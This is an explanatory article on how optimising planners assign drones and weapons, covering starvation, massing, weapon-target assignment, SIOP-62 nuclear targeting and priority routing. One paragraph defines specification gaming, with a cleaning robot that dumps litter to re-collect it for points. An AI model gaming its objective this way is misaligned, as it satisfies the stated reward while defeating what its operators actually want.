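# Starvation of low-priority tasks and other optimal but unintended allocations of uncrewed vehicles

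## How a weighted planner assigns vehicles, and when an optimal plan is still a failure

Task assignment for uncrewed vehicles means deciding which drone, ground robot or boat does which job, and when. Software called a planner usually decides this. People assign each job a value, the planner searches for the plan with the highest total value, and a commander approves the plan or lets it run. A plan can reach the highest total the available vehicles allow and still be one the commander would reject. It may send too many drones to the most valuable target, leave a dull but necessary job waiting all day, or switch vehicles back and forth between two jobs so that they finish neither.

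Armed forces are short of people, so they want planners that let one person supervise several vehicles. In *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) reported that a single Predator drone took up the full attention of two operators, and they expected too few trained pilots for future missions. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) call the drawback of such planners brittleness. A planner maximises the value of a formula, called the objective function, which contains only the quantities its designers thought of, in proportions they usually fixed beforehand.

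### The sum that the planner maximises

A task is anything a vehicle can go and do, such as photographing a bridge or following a truck. In its basic form the assignment problem is

$$\max \sum_i \sum_j w_j\, v_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le L_i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *i* indexes the vehicles and *j* the tasks. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if vehicle *i* does task *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is how much task *j* counts, and $v_{ij}$ is how well vehicle *i* would do it, for instance its chance of success. Vehicle *i* can take at most $L_i$ tasks, and each task gets at most one vehicle, though some planners allow more.

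Bertuccelli and colleagues combine $w_j$ and $v_{ij}$ into a single score, which may depend on the vehicle's whole route. One of their scores starts with a fixed value for the task and discounts it for each unit of time the vehicle takes to get there. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 a minute, a 10-point task ten minutes away is worth about 6 points. *Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic Environments* (Alqefari and Menai, 2025), a review of work from 2013 to 2024, gives nearly the same formulation. It includes a time window for each task and a second sum to minimize, made up of quantities such as distance or energy.

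The limits guarantee that some tasks go undone, whatever the weights. If there are four tasks and three vehicles that can take one each, the weights only determine which task is left out.

### Why a bigger weight may change nothing

Suppose the three vehicles are equally good at every task, so that every $v_{ij}$ is 1. Three of the tasks are worth 10, 8 and 6 points, and the fourth is a routine patrol worth 1. The best plan scores 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 and drops the patrol. The commander wants some patrolling, so she raises the patrol's weight.

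| Weight of the patrol | Total without the patrol | Total with the patrol in place of the 6-point task | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 19 | 10, 8, 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 23 | 10, 8, 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | tie |
| 7 | 24 | 25 | 10, 8, patrol |
| 100 | 24 | 118 | 10, 8, patrol |

Raising the patrol's weight from 1 to 5 still gets it no vehicle. At 7 it gets a whole vehicle, and the 6-point task, which nobody had meant to give up, gets none. Raising the weight further, even to 100, adds no more patrolling. The patrol's weight has no effect until it exceeds that of the least valuable task that still gets a vehicle. If the planner instead divided vehicles in proportion to weight, a patrol worth 5 would get about half a vehicle (5/29 of three) and a patrol worth 7 about two-thirds of one.

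The threshold also depends on the circumstances. If every vehicle had only a 50% chance of completing the 6-point task, that task would contribute 3 points to the sum, and the patrol would displace it at any weight above 3. So a weight that a commander has found to work for the patrol may not work when the tasks or distances change.

This behaviour is general. In *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, Spitzer and Sanson (2026) study how a machine-learning model can estimate the coefficients of an optimisation problem of this kind. They start from the difficulty that the optimal decision is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same over a region of coefficients and then switches. The distance from the current coefficients to the nearest switch is the stability radius. In the example that distance is 5/√2, or about 3.5, and the shortest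 way to reach the switch is to raise the patrol's weight by 2.5 points and lower the 6-point task's weight by 2.5. Spitzer and Sanson also prove that multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter. Weights of 100, 80, 60 and 10 would produce the same plan as 10, 8, 6 and 1.

The switch is easy to miss because the plan changes all at once while the best available total does not jump. The total stays at 24 until the patrol's weight reaches 6, then rises point for point with the weight. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, show the same contrast for linear programs, problems in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. In one small example they move a parameter from −7.1 to −7, and the smallest optimal value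 of one variable falls from 3 to 0. They find that the jump disappears if one accepts solutions very slightly worse than the optimum. But that remedy requires decisions that can vary by fractions, and vehicles cannot be divided. With whole vehicles, a tolerance only changes the weight at which the jump occurs. A commander who accepts 95 per cent of the best total could have the patrol at a weight of 5, where it lowers the total from 24 by one point, but not at a weight of 1, where it lowers the total by five.

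### Replanning, and planning by auction

Most missions need more than one plan because new tasks appear and vehicles break down. The planner then solves the assignment again with the new information, which is called replanning. In the test bed that Clare and colleagues used, the software alerted the operator whenever it found a plan at least 5 per cent better than the current one. Solving the whole assignment again takes time, so some methods reopen only part of the plan. Alqefari and Menai describe two that release low-priority tasks for reassignment when something new turns up. In simulations of one of them, eight drones received 80 tasks and then 8 more. This approach is quick and leaves important tasks undisturbed, but low-priority tasks can lose their place in the plan each time it changes.

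Many planners have no central computer, and the vehicles assign tasks among themselves through something like an auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the best-known method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). Each vehicle builds a list of tasks by repeatedly adding the one that would most increase its own plan's score, and it bids the amount of that increase. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task. A vehicle that loses a task also gives up every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those gains assuming it would do the lost one. Bidding repeats until no two vehicles claim the same task. In the example, all three vehicles bid 10 for the top task, and a tie-break awards it to one of them. The other two bid 8 for the next task, the loser takes the 6-point task,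 and no vehicle ever bids on the patrol.

The auction produces a conflict-free plan as long as adding other tasks to a vehicle's list first never makes a task worth more to that vehicle. Bertuccelli and colleagues report that the algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least half of the optimal total and reached about 93 per cent in tests. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies a variant to satellites, scoring a set of observations by how well it covers the mission and basing the bid for each observation on how much it changes that score.

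### A test for an unintended plan

"Unintended" has to mean more than "unwelcome", because any plan for four tasks and three vehicles will disappoint someone. As a workable test, a plan is unintended if the commander, shown the plan and its consequences, would change it even though the solver made no error. Suppose the patrol keeps a supply road open. A commander who learns that the road will close by evening would assign a vehicle to the patrol and drop the 6-point task, so the plan was unintended. If the patrol is there only for good order, the commander would leave the plan alone. The patrol is still neglected, but the commander has accepted this because vehicles are scarce.

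The words "and its consequences" matter because people also reject good plans. Participants in the experiment by Clare and colleagues complained about the planner, one of them because it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles looked idle. Their trust fell when a plan did not look logical to them, regardless of its quality. Their training was designed to take 45 minutes and they knew little about the constraints behind the plan, so their first reaction is weak evidence that anything was wrong with it.

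Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which six participants planned drone missions and were instructed to collect the most target value in the least time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that gave participants no control over the weights. Afterwards the participants said they had also considered other things, including how much risk they were willing to run. The result may mean that people spoil good plans, or that the official measures left out something any sensible commander would care about. Six people are too few to tell which, and probably both happened. In the test, the commander therefore has to see what a change gives up as well as what it gains. In the example, the change gives up five points and whatever the 6-point task was meant to achieve.

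It would also be unfair to judge a plan by hindsight. If a plan ignored an empty road and an ambush happened there that night, the ambush does not make it a bad plan unless someone could have foreseen it when the planner ran. Two commanders may also disagree, so that the same plan is unintended for one and fine for the other. The test cannot settle this, and perhaps should not, since the weights were supposed to express a particular person's priorities.

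Some planning software comes close to running the test. The operators in the Clare experiment could drag an unassigned task into the plan, have the planner work out a new schedule around it, and compare the new schedule with the old one before accepting either. Sometimes there were too few vehicles to fit the task into any schedule. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended the bundle algorithm so that one party can bid on behalf of another, which allows any degree of human control, up to a person making the whole allocation.

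A task can also go undone for reasons unrelated to what the objective function rewards. If the solver returns a plan that includes the patrol when the patrol's weight is 1, and reports that plan as optimal, it has miscalculated and the software needs fixing. If the solver is approximate, a guarantee of half the optimum would by itself permit a plan worth 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 out of 24, which leaves the most valuable task undone. A better solver would help in that case, but changing the weights would not.

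Messages can also go missing. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, cite earlier tests in which lossy networks left some tasks unassigned and others assigned twice. In their own allocation trials, an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm lost stability or viability as the links got worse. Their benchmark weights every target equally, so differences in weight cannot have caused this.

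None of these repairs prevents an unintended plan. Even with a flawless solver and perfect radio links, no vehicle flies the patrol in the example, because 24 is more than 19.

### The vocabulary of failure and repair

Massing occurs when a planner assigns more vehicles to a high-valued target than the commander would want. It can happen when the planner allows several vehicles per task and the marginal gain, the amount one more vehicle adds to the objective function, shrinks too slowly as vehicles are added. Starvation occurs when a task stays unserved through repeated replanning because the planner keeps assigning vehicles to higher-valued tasks. Churning occurs when the planner reassigns vehicles between tasks so often that they can't finish any of them.

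Supporting tasks, such as relaying radio signals, are especially vulnerable to starvation because their value lies mostly in making other tasks possible. The basic formula adds up tasks one at a time and has no term for this dependence. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, extended the bundle algorithm so that the value of one task can depend on whether some vehicle has taken another.

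Common fixes either change task values over time or limit the number of vehicles each task gets. Ageing raises a task's value the longer it waits. If the patrol gained a point at every replanning, it would overtake the 6-point task in the seventh plan. A floor is a hard minimum on the number of vehicles a task gets, and a cap is a hard maximum. With a floor of one vehicle on the patrol and the original weights, the plan totals 19 points, five fewer than without the floor. The commander can see this loss directly, without searching for the weight at which the plan changes.

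The remaining terms come from outside vehicle planning. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they really want. For example, a school might optimise exam marks in place of learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way that its author did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up could earn more points by emptying its bin onto the floor and picking the litter up again.

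## Weapon–target assignment that masses weapons on the top target

The basic formula allows each task at most one vehicle. Planners for attack and air defence usually drop that limit because a single weapon may miss. They then need a rule for how to value a second or third weapon on the same target, and with the wrong rule, the optimal plan sends every weapon to the most valuable target. Operations researchers have worked on this problem, called weapon–target assignment, since the 1950s. The weapons can be missiles, interceptors that shoot missiles down, or drones that crash into their targets.

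### What one more weapon adds

Take a target worth $V$ points that a single hit destroys. Each weapon hits with probability $p$, and whether one hits has no bearing on the others. The target survives $n$ weapons only if all of them miss, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected value destroyed is

$$V\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

The *k*-th weapon makes a difference only if the first *k* − 1 have all missed. Its marginal gain is therefore

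$$V p\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With *p* = 0.5, each weapon adds half as much as the one before it. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives the general version, in which the chance of success depends on both the type of weapon and the target.

A linear score adds $Vp$ for every weapon assigned to a target. This is correct for the first weapon, but with two or more, the score counts the destruction of the same target more than once.

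Deleting the one-vehicle limit from the basic formula makes the score linear, which is easy to do by accident. Fast solvers for linear problems are widely available, but speed is not a good reason to keep a linear score, because a curved one can also be solved quickly. Norkin replaces the curve with many short straight segments, which a standard solver can handle. An example with 14 targets and 65 weapons took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

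### Eight drones and three targets

Suppose a commander has eight drones, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and three targets worth 100, 20 and 4 points. The marginal gains are as follows.

| Drone sent to the target | Target worth 100 | Target worth 20 | Target worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 2nd | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 3rd | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5th | 3.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
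| 6th | 1.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

Under the linear score, every row would look like the first, with all eight drones going to the top target. That plan would score 400 points, although the target is worth 100 and the plan's true expected value is 99.6.

The best plan under the correct model uses the eight largest numbers in the table. Five are in the first column and three in the second, so the drones split 5, 3 and 0, for a total of 96.875 + 17.5 = 114.375. Picking the largest numbers works because the gains in each column shrink with each added drone. The last three drones of the linear plan add a total of 2.7 points on the top target, but would add 17.5 on the second.

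The third target still gets no drones, because its first drone would add 2 points, while the third drone on the second target adds 2.5. Requiring at least one drone on the third target gives a plan of 5, 2 and 1, worth 113.875, which is half a point less than the 5, 3, 0 plan. Raising the third target's value would have no effect until it passed 5, the same kind of threshold as the patrol's. Diminishing returns therefore prevent the pile-up on the top target, but they don't guarantee that a small task gets done. If the third target is, say, a radar that will guide the next attack, a commander would readily give up the half point, so the 5, 3, 0 plan is unintended too.

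In that case the fault is in adding up the targets separately. Norkin also describes an objective for commanders who can't put relative values on their targets: the probability of hitting all of them. The 5, 3, 0 plan scores zero by that measure. The best split is 3, 3 and 2, in any order, with a 57 per cent chance of destroying all three.

### When the hit probability is wrong

The planner treats *p* as known. The next table shows what happens to the two plans when the true value is something else.

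| True hit probability | Best plan | Value of best plan | Value of 5, 3, 0 | Value of 8, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8, 0, 0 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.3 | 6, 2, 0 | 98.4 | 96.3 | 94.2 |
| 0.5 | 5, 3, 0 | 114.4 | 114.4 | 99.6 |
| 0.7 | 4, 3, 1 | 121.5 | 119.2 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 3, 3, 2 | 123.8 | 120.0 | 100.0 |

If each drone has a 0.2 chance of destroying its target, the seemingly absurd plan of sending eight drones to the top target is the best one available. The eighth drone adds 4.2 points there, slightly more than the 4 points from a first drone on the second target. Whether eight drones on one target is a mistake therefore depends on how effective the drones are, which nobody can tell from the plan alone.

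The model also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that the coordinates of each target have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, in which case every drone sent there misses. If the coordinates are right, each drone hits with probability 0.625, so a single drone still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but no number of drones can raise the chance of destroying the top target above 80 per cent. The best plan is now 4, 3 and 1, worth 95.6 points. The 5, 3 and 0 plan is worth 94.6, although the planner reported 114.4. Records of attacks by single drones would not reveal the problem, because the hit rate would be 50 per cent whether or not misses are independent.

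### How published planners spread their weapons

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes a standard formulation that gives each pairing of an interceptor with a target a linear score, which is a weighted sum of distance, relative speed, threat level and relevance to the mission. The planner minimises the total score, and the only constraint is that each interceptor takes exactly one target. No term in the total depends on more than one interceptor, so each takes the target with the lowest score for it, even if they all go to the same one.

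Autenrieb and Ostermann present this freedom as an advantage, since spare interceptors can back each other up and ignore decoys. This is fair, but the formula contains no hit probability, so it gives a useful backup and a wasted interceptor the same value. Their fuller statement of the problem requires at least one interceptor per target when there are enough interceptors, but the linear version omits this requirement.

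Their own planner replaces the formula with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, which assigns the interceptors based on a description of the scene in its prompt. They tested it in one simulation, with ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre. The interceptors stopped all ten within 290 seconds, and the classical methods did about as well. This is weak evidence about massing because the software checks each answer against the floor of one interceptor per target, and with ten of each, only one-to-one plans can pass. A useful test would have more interceptors than targets, and interceptors that sometimes miss.

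Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, measure each target by the logarithm of its remaining value. This makes the problem easier to solve, but it also removes the diminishing returns from assigning more weapons to the same target. Every target starts at 2, and each weapon subtracts 1, so two weapons on one target leave the same total (0 + 2) as one weapon on each of two targets (1 + 1). Without the logarithm, the first plan would leave 8.4 points of surviving value and the second 5.4, so the planner would spread the weapons without further measures. The authors noticed that their formula could concentrate weapons on one target and took two steps to counter this.

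Their first remedy adds the value of the largest surviving target to the sum, which makes the totals 4 and 3 and favours spreading the weapons. The second caps the number of weapons at two per target. They simulated two launchers defending one point against 6 and then 12 incoming targets. They ran each case with and without rules to stop interceptors from colliding or homing in on each other.

With 6 targets, the planner assigned 10 weapons without the interference rules and 8 with them. With 12 targets, it assigned 14 and 12 weapons according to Shin and colleagues' table, but 16 and 11 according to their text. The table is probably right, because only its numbers match the objective values they report. All 12 targets got at least one weapon without the interference rules, but some got none with them. Shin and colleagues did not run the planner without the cap or without the extra term,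 so their results don't show how much either contributed.

The next table returns to a hit probability of 0.5 and shows the true expected values for both scores under caps of different sizes.

| Cap per target | Linear score | True value | Correct model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 62 | 1, 1, 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 93 | 2, 2, 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 108 | 3, 3, 2 | 108 |
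| 4 | 4, 4, 0 | 112.5 | 4, 3, 1 | 113.25 |
| 5 | 5, 3, 0 | 114.375 | 5, 3, 0 | 114.375 |
| 6 | 6, 2, 0 | 113.4 | 5, 3, 0 | 114.375 |
| none | 8, 0, 0 | 99.6 | 5, 3, 0 | 114.375 |

With a well-chosen cap, the linear score does as well as the correct model, or nearly as well. A cap of one or two does worse than no cap, because it leaves drones idle while the top target still has a good chance of surviving. The best cap depends on the hit probability, so whoever sets it needs the same information that the correct model uses.

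The simplest auctions allow only one winner per task. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Distributed Marginal Return* about the single-task version of the bundle algorithm. Simply letting it accept several winners per task would not work, because each bidder would calculate its gain as if it were the only one joining the task. Two drones would each claim the 50 points that only the first can add.

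Their method instead works in rounds. Each vehicle lists every change to the assignment of one of its own weapons that would improve the current plan, along with the change's marginal gain. The vehicles share these lists and accept the change with the largest gain. They then delete every other change that uses the same weapon or affects the same target, accept the best remaining change, and repeat until no changes are left. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains accepted in one round add up exactly, because each target's contribution depends only on the weapons assigned to it.

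In the eight-drone example, each of the first two rounds adds one drone to every target. The third round adds the last two drones, for a split of 3, 3, 2. A drone then moves from the third target to the first as soon as it is worth more there, which changes the split to 4, 3, 1 in the fourth round and 5, 3, 0 in the fifth.

Mammadov and colleagues tested the method on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 vehicles and 10 weapons per vehicle. From the first round on, it had a lower median objective value (lower is better) than the single-task auction and GRAPE, a method based on game theory. On 100 smaller problems, with 2 to 5 targets and at most 9 weapons, it came very close to the true optimum within one or two rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the single-task auction was at a disadvantage because it can't put two weapons on one target. The example suggests that the method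 needs more rounds when there are many weapons and few targets, because each target can gain only one weapon per round. In all of these tests the vehicles knew their exact hit probabilities, so the tests measured how well the method solves the model but didn't check whether the model is right.

Mammadov and colleagues also include a cost for each weapon in their objective. If the example deducted 3 points for each drone used, the plan would send 5, 2 and 0 drones to the three targets and keep one at base.

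### SIOP-62: stacking weapons to reach a required probability

The clearest documented case of massing weapons on single targets is SIOP-62, the first unified United States plan for nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it in December 1960, and it took effect the following April. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) cites a Navy inquiry which found that people did most of the targeting and computers did less than 5 per cent.

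The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. The declassified text, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes how planners chose targets and assigned weapons to them. They reduced a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered these with 1,060 aim points. They then scheduled weapons for each aim point until they reached the "desired assurance" of delivery. At full readiness the force carried 3,267 weapons, about three per aim point.

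The policy required at least a 75 per cent chance of delivering the necessary weapons. The plan averaged about 85 per cent, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* says this raised the number of weapons required. Burr, working partly from censored documents, infers a further requirement of a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear forces. He reports that planners would assign several weapons to one aim point to meet such criteria.

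Raising the required probability of success slightly can mean assigning another weapon to the target. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of success (an illustration, not a figure from the plan), a 75 per cent requirement would take two weapons, 85 per cent three, 90 per cent four and 95 per cent five. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) reports that by June 1964 the required probability for the top-priority nuclear targets was 95 per cent.

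The stacking therefore came from a constraint rather than a weight. A planner using weights assigns another weapon to a target only if that weapon would contribute less against any other target. With a required probability, planners keep adding weapons until they reach it, and lowering the target's value would not reduce the number. Values did play some part in SIOP-62, since the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the effort against each target also matched its worth. The number of available weapons may also have mattered. The Pacific Command's representative warned that the same approach would produce another plan that used every weapon.

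The Strategic Air Command history records that the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that SIOP-62's assurance rules would put multiple weapons on many targets. They also objected that planners counted only blast damage and left out fire and radiation. This is another case of a wrong *p*. If planners enter a weapon's chance of causing the required damage as 50 per cent when it is really 70 per cent, they need four weapons instead of two to meet a 90 per cent requirement. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning staff, considered the guidance good enough for the next plan, so SIOP-62 meets the test for an unintended plan from the Navy's point of view but not from his.

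### When concentration is right

A commander may well want many weapons on one target, for example when each weapon is unlikely to hit, as in the case with a hit probability of 0.2. Norkin's 14-target example also includes weak weapons. The survival probabilities he reports fit a plan that assigns 13 weapons to one target, each with a 10 per cent chance of hitting, and 17 weapons to another, each with a 3 per cent chance, plus one better weapon. A cap of two per target would leave at least 37 of his 65 weapons unused. In the eight-drone example with a hit probability of 0.2, the same cap lowers the expected value from 83.2 points to 44.6.

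Some targets also have to be hit almost for certain, such as a missile heading for a city. Norkin includes a required probability in his model for this reason. With *p* back at 0.5, meeting a required 99 per cent chance of hitting the top target takes seven drones, and the best plan becomes 7, 1 and 0. This plan is worth 109.2 points, 5.2 fewer than the unconstrained plan.

Attacking in sequence can reduce the number of drones needed for the same chance of destroying the target. Five drones sent together have a 97 per cent chance. If they attack one at a time and stop after the first hit, the chance is the same, but the attack uses fewer than two drones on average, leaving the rest for other targets. This requires time between attacks and a reliable way to see whether the last one worked, and neither may be available against a fast-moving missile.

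Massing drones on one target is also right when a single hit won't destroy it. If the top target takes two hits, the first drone sent to it adds nothing and the second and third add 25 points each. The best plan sends 6, 2 and 0 drones to the three targets and is worth 104.1 points. A cap of two drones per target would reduce the total to 43.

Methods that add one weapon at a time also fail in this case, because they rely on each added weapon gaining less than the one before. No vehicle would bid to send the first drone to the top target, since one drone alone adds nothing. All eight drones would go to the two lesser targets, for 22.9 points. Allowing bids for pairs of drones would fix this, but only if someone knows beforehand that the top target takes two hits.

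## Low-priority requests that are never served in vehicle routing

A commander can spot massing in a single plan, but starvation only over a sequence of plans, each of which may look sensible on its own.

Suppose one drone does one task per planning cycle, and a new 10-point task arrives every cycle. A 1-point task, photographing a drainage culvert, has been on the list since the start. In every cycle, the planner correctly picks the task worth more points, so the drone never photographs the culvert.

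Even a planner given every future request in advance would leave the culvert out, because over 100 cycles the drone earns 1,000 points if it ignores the culvert and 991 if it photographs it once. Photographing it reduces the plan's value by nine-tenths in a single cycle, but by less than 1 per cent over all 100. A commander who approves plans one at a time sees only the first figure, so she may approve all 100 plans even though she would change the sequence if she saw it whole.

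The word "starvation" comes from computer scheduling. An operating system that always runs the most important program first may never run the least important one. A common remedy is ageing, which raises a task's priority as it waits. This also works for the culvert. If its value rises by 0.5 points per cycle, it equals the 10-point tasks after 18 cycles and is chosen in the next one.

### How long the low class waits

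In that example the important tasks take up all of the drone's time. If they leave some of it free, the drone eventually reaches the low-priority task, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can predict how long that takes.

Suppose requests arrive at random in two classes. The drone always takes high-priority requests first but finishes any job it has started. Let *a* be the load of the high class, meaning the share of the drone's time that its requests need, and *b* the load of the low class. *R* is the mean remaining service time, the average time a new request waits for the drone to finish its current job. Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory / Priority queues*, derives the average waits:

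$$W_1 = \frac{R}{1-a} \qquad\qquad W_2 = \frac{R}{(1-a)(1-a-b)}$$

A high-priority request waits for the current job and for the high-priority requests already in line, so $W_1 = R + aW_1$. A low-priority request waits for everything already in line and for every high-priority request that arrives while it is waiting, so $W_2 = R + aW_1 + bW_2 + aW_2$. The last term, which accounts for these later arrivals, adds most of the extra delay.

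Suppose job lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so there are many short jobs and a few long ones. With *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.15, the drone receives 4.8 high-priority and 0.9 low-priority requests an hour. Lui's *Computer System Performance Evaluation* gives the formula for *R*. Here, *R* is the total load times the mean of the squared job length, divided by twice the mean length, or 0.95 × 200/20 = 9.5 minutes. The next table keeps *a* at 0.80 and varies *b*, with all waits in minutes.

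| Low-priority load *b* | Total load | High-priority wait | Low-priority wait | Wait for both if first come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 42.5 | 283 | 57 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 45 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 950 | 190 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 49.5 | 4,950 | 990 |
| 0.199 | 0.999 | 50 | 49,950 | 9,990 |

At a total load of 0.95, the average low-priority request waits almost 16 hours, while the drone does about 95 other jobs. If the planner replans after each job, it passes over the request about 95 times in a row. As the total load approaches 1, the low-priority wait grows without limit, but the high-priority wait stays below 50 minutes, so someone who monitors only high-priority requests would not notice the growing delay.

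A small increase in high-priority work has a similar effect. If *a* rises from 0.80 to 0.84 while *b* stays at 0.15, about one extra high-priority request arrives every four hours. The high-priority wait rises from 47.5 to 62 minutes, and the low-priority wait rises from 950 minutes to more than four days.

Strict priority doesn't shorten the average wait over all requests, which is 190 minutes either way. In this example, any rule that keeps the drone busy while requests are waiting, never interrupts a job and ignores job lengths must satisfy

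$$0.80\,W_1 + 0.15\,W_2 = 180.5$$

This equation determines how much any repair that follows such a rule must lengthen the high-priority wait to shorten the low-priority one. Halving the low-priority wait to 475 minutes would raise the high-priority wait from 47.5 to about 137 minutes.

Weights are a poor way to reach such a compromise. Suppose the planner minimises $cW_1 + (1-c)W_2$, where *c* is the weight of the high class. The equation above describes a straight line, so the minimum lies at one of its ends, as with the patrol's weight. If *c* is above about 0.84, strict priority for the high class is optimal, and the low class waits 950 minutes. Below that, it is optimal to serve the low class first, and the high class waits 224 minutes while the low class waits 11.

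### Routing drones to requests in several places

The queueing model leaves out travel. A drone that has to fly to each request can spend less time on each low-priority request by grouping requests that are close together. Smith, Pavone and colleagues (2010) analysed this case in *Dynamic Vehicle Routing with Priority Classes of Stochastic Demands* and named drone surveillance as an application.

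In their model, *n* vehicles with speed *v* serve an area of size *A*. Requests in *m* classes appear at random places, and class *i* has an arrival rate of $\lambda_i$. A vehicle must fly to each request and spend some time there. The delay $D_i$ runs from a request's arrival until a vehicle has finished serving it, and the aim is to minimise the weighted sum

$$c_1D_1 + c_2D_2 + \cdots + c_mD_m$$

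where the weights add up to 1. If each class's weight equals its share of all requests, the sum is simply the average delay. A class with a weight of 0.5 therefore has low priority if it accounts for 90 per cent of the requests.

Smith and colleagues first proved a lower bound that no routing policy can beat when the vehicles are close to fully loaded. With the classes numbered from the highest priority per request to the lowest, it is

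$$D \ge \frac{B}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(c_i + 2\sum_{j>i} c_j\Big)\lambda_i, \qquad B = \frac{\beta^2 A}{n^2v^2(1-\varrho)^2}$$

Here ϱ is the share of their time that the vehicles spend working on site, and β is a constant, about 0.712, from the problem of finding the shortest tour through random points. The proof relies on the fact that vehicles can fly only in the time left over from on-site work. When few requests are waiting, they are far apart, and flying between them takes longer than the time available. The backlog therefore has to grow until neighbouring requests are close enough to fly between in that time. Halving the time available for flying quadruples the bound.

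The waits that produce this bound depend on the ranking of the classes, not the size of their weights. With two equally common classes, the low class waits three times as long as the high class, whether its weight is 0.4 or 0.01. Smith and colleagues thought the bound could be tightened, so these waits may not be achievable. Still, the bound does not imply that efficient routing must abandon the low class.

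Their policy, called Separate Queues, divides the area into equal regions with one vehicle in each. The vehicle picks a class at random, using a fixed probability $p_i$ for each class, and picks again if that class has no requests waiting. It then plans the shortest tour through all the waiting requests of that class, serves them and picks again. Near full load, the delay of class *i* is at most

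$$D_i \le \frac{B}{p_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_j p_j}\Big)^2$$

Setting each probability equal to the class's weight keeps the weighted sum within a factor of $2m^2$ of the lower bound, where $m$ is the number of classes. The factor is 8 for two classes and 32 for four, regardless of the weights, arrival rates or number of vehicles. Pavone, Smith and colleagues (2009) had published the same guarantee a year earlier in *Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing with Multiple Classes of Demands*. For two classes, it improved on an older policy's factor of 12.

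A class with a small weight waits a long time under this policy, but not for ever. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit on the low-priority class's delay is 99 times the limit for the high-priority class. If a class's probability of being chosen were zero, its delay would have no limit, so Smith and colleagues require every probability to be positive. Because the choice is random, a class with a probability of 0.01 still has about a 5 per cent chance of being passed over for 300 tours in a row if high-priority requests are always waiting.

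The guarantee protects the low class much less than the policy does, because it covers only the weighted sum. Suppose there are two classes, the low class has a weight of 0.01, and the best possible sum is 60 minutes. A policy with a sum of 480 minutes would meet the guarantee's factor of 8, even if nearly all of that sum came from low-priority requests that waited 33 days.

Abolishing priorities would prevent the starvation of low-priority requests, but high-priority requests could wait much longer. Suppose low-priority requests are 1,000 times as common as high-priority ones and carry a weight of 0.005, and take the high class's arrival rate as 1. If the vehicles ignored priorities and toured all waiting requests together, the limit on the delay would be 1,001*B* for both classes. Separate Queues lowers the high class's limit by 99 per cent, to about 10.5*B*, and roughly doubles the low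 class's, to about 2,091*B*. In the single queue, strict priority multiplied the low class's wait by five, compared with first come, first served. Separate Queues does better here because a single tour clears every waiting low-priority request.

Smith and colleagues also simulated a simple improvement, in which a vehicle on a tour serves new requests that appear within a set distance of its route. With two classes and one vehicle, this roughly halved the expected delay, for example from 3,380 to 1,770 time units at a load of 0.70. The vehicle can then serve low-priority requests near its route with little effect on high-priority ones.

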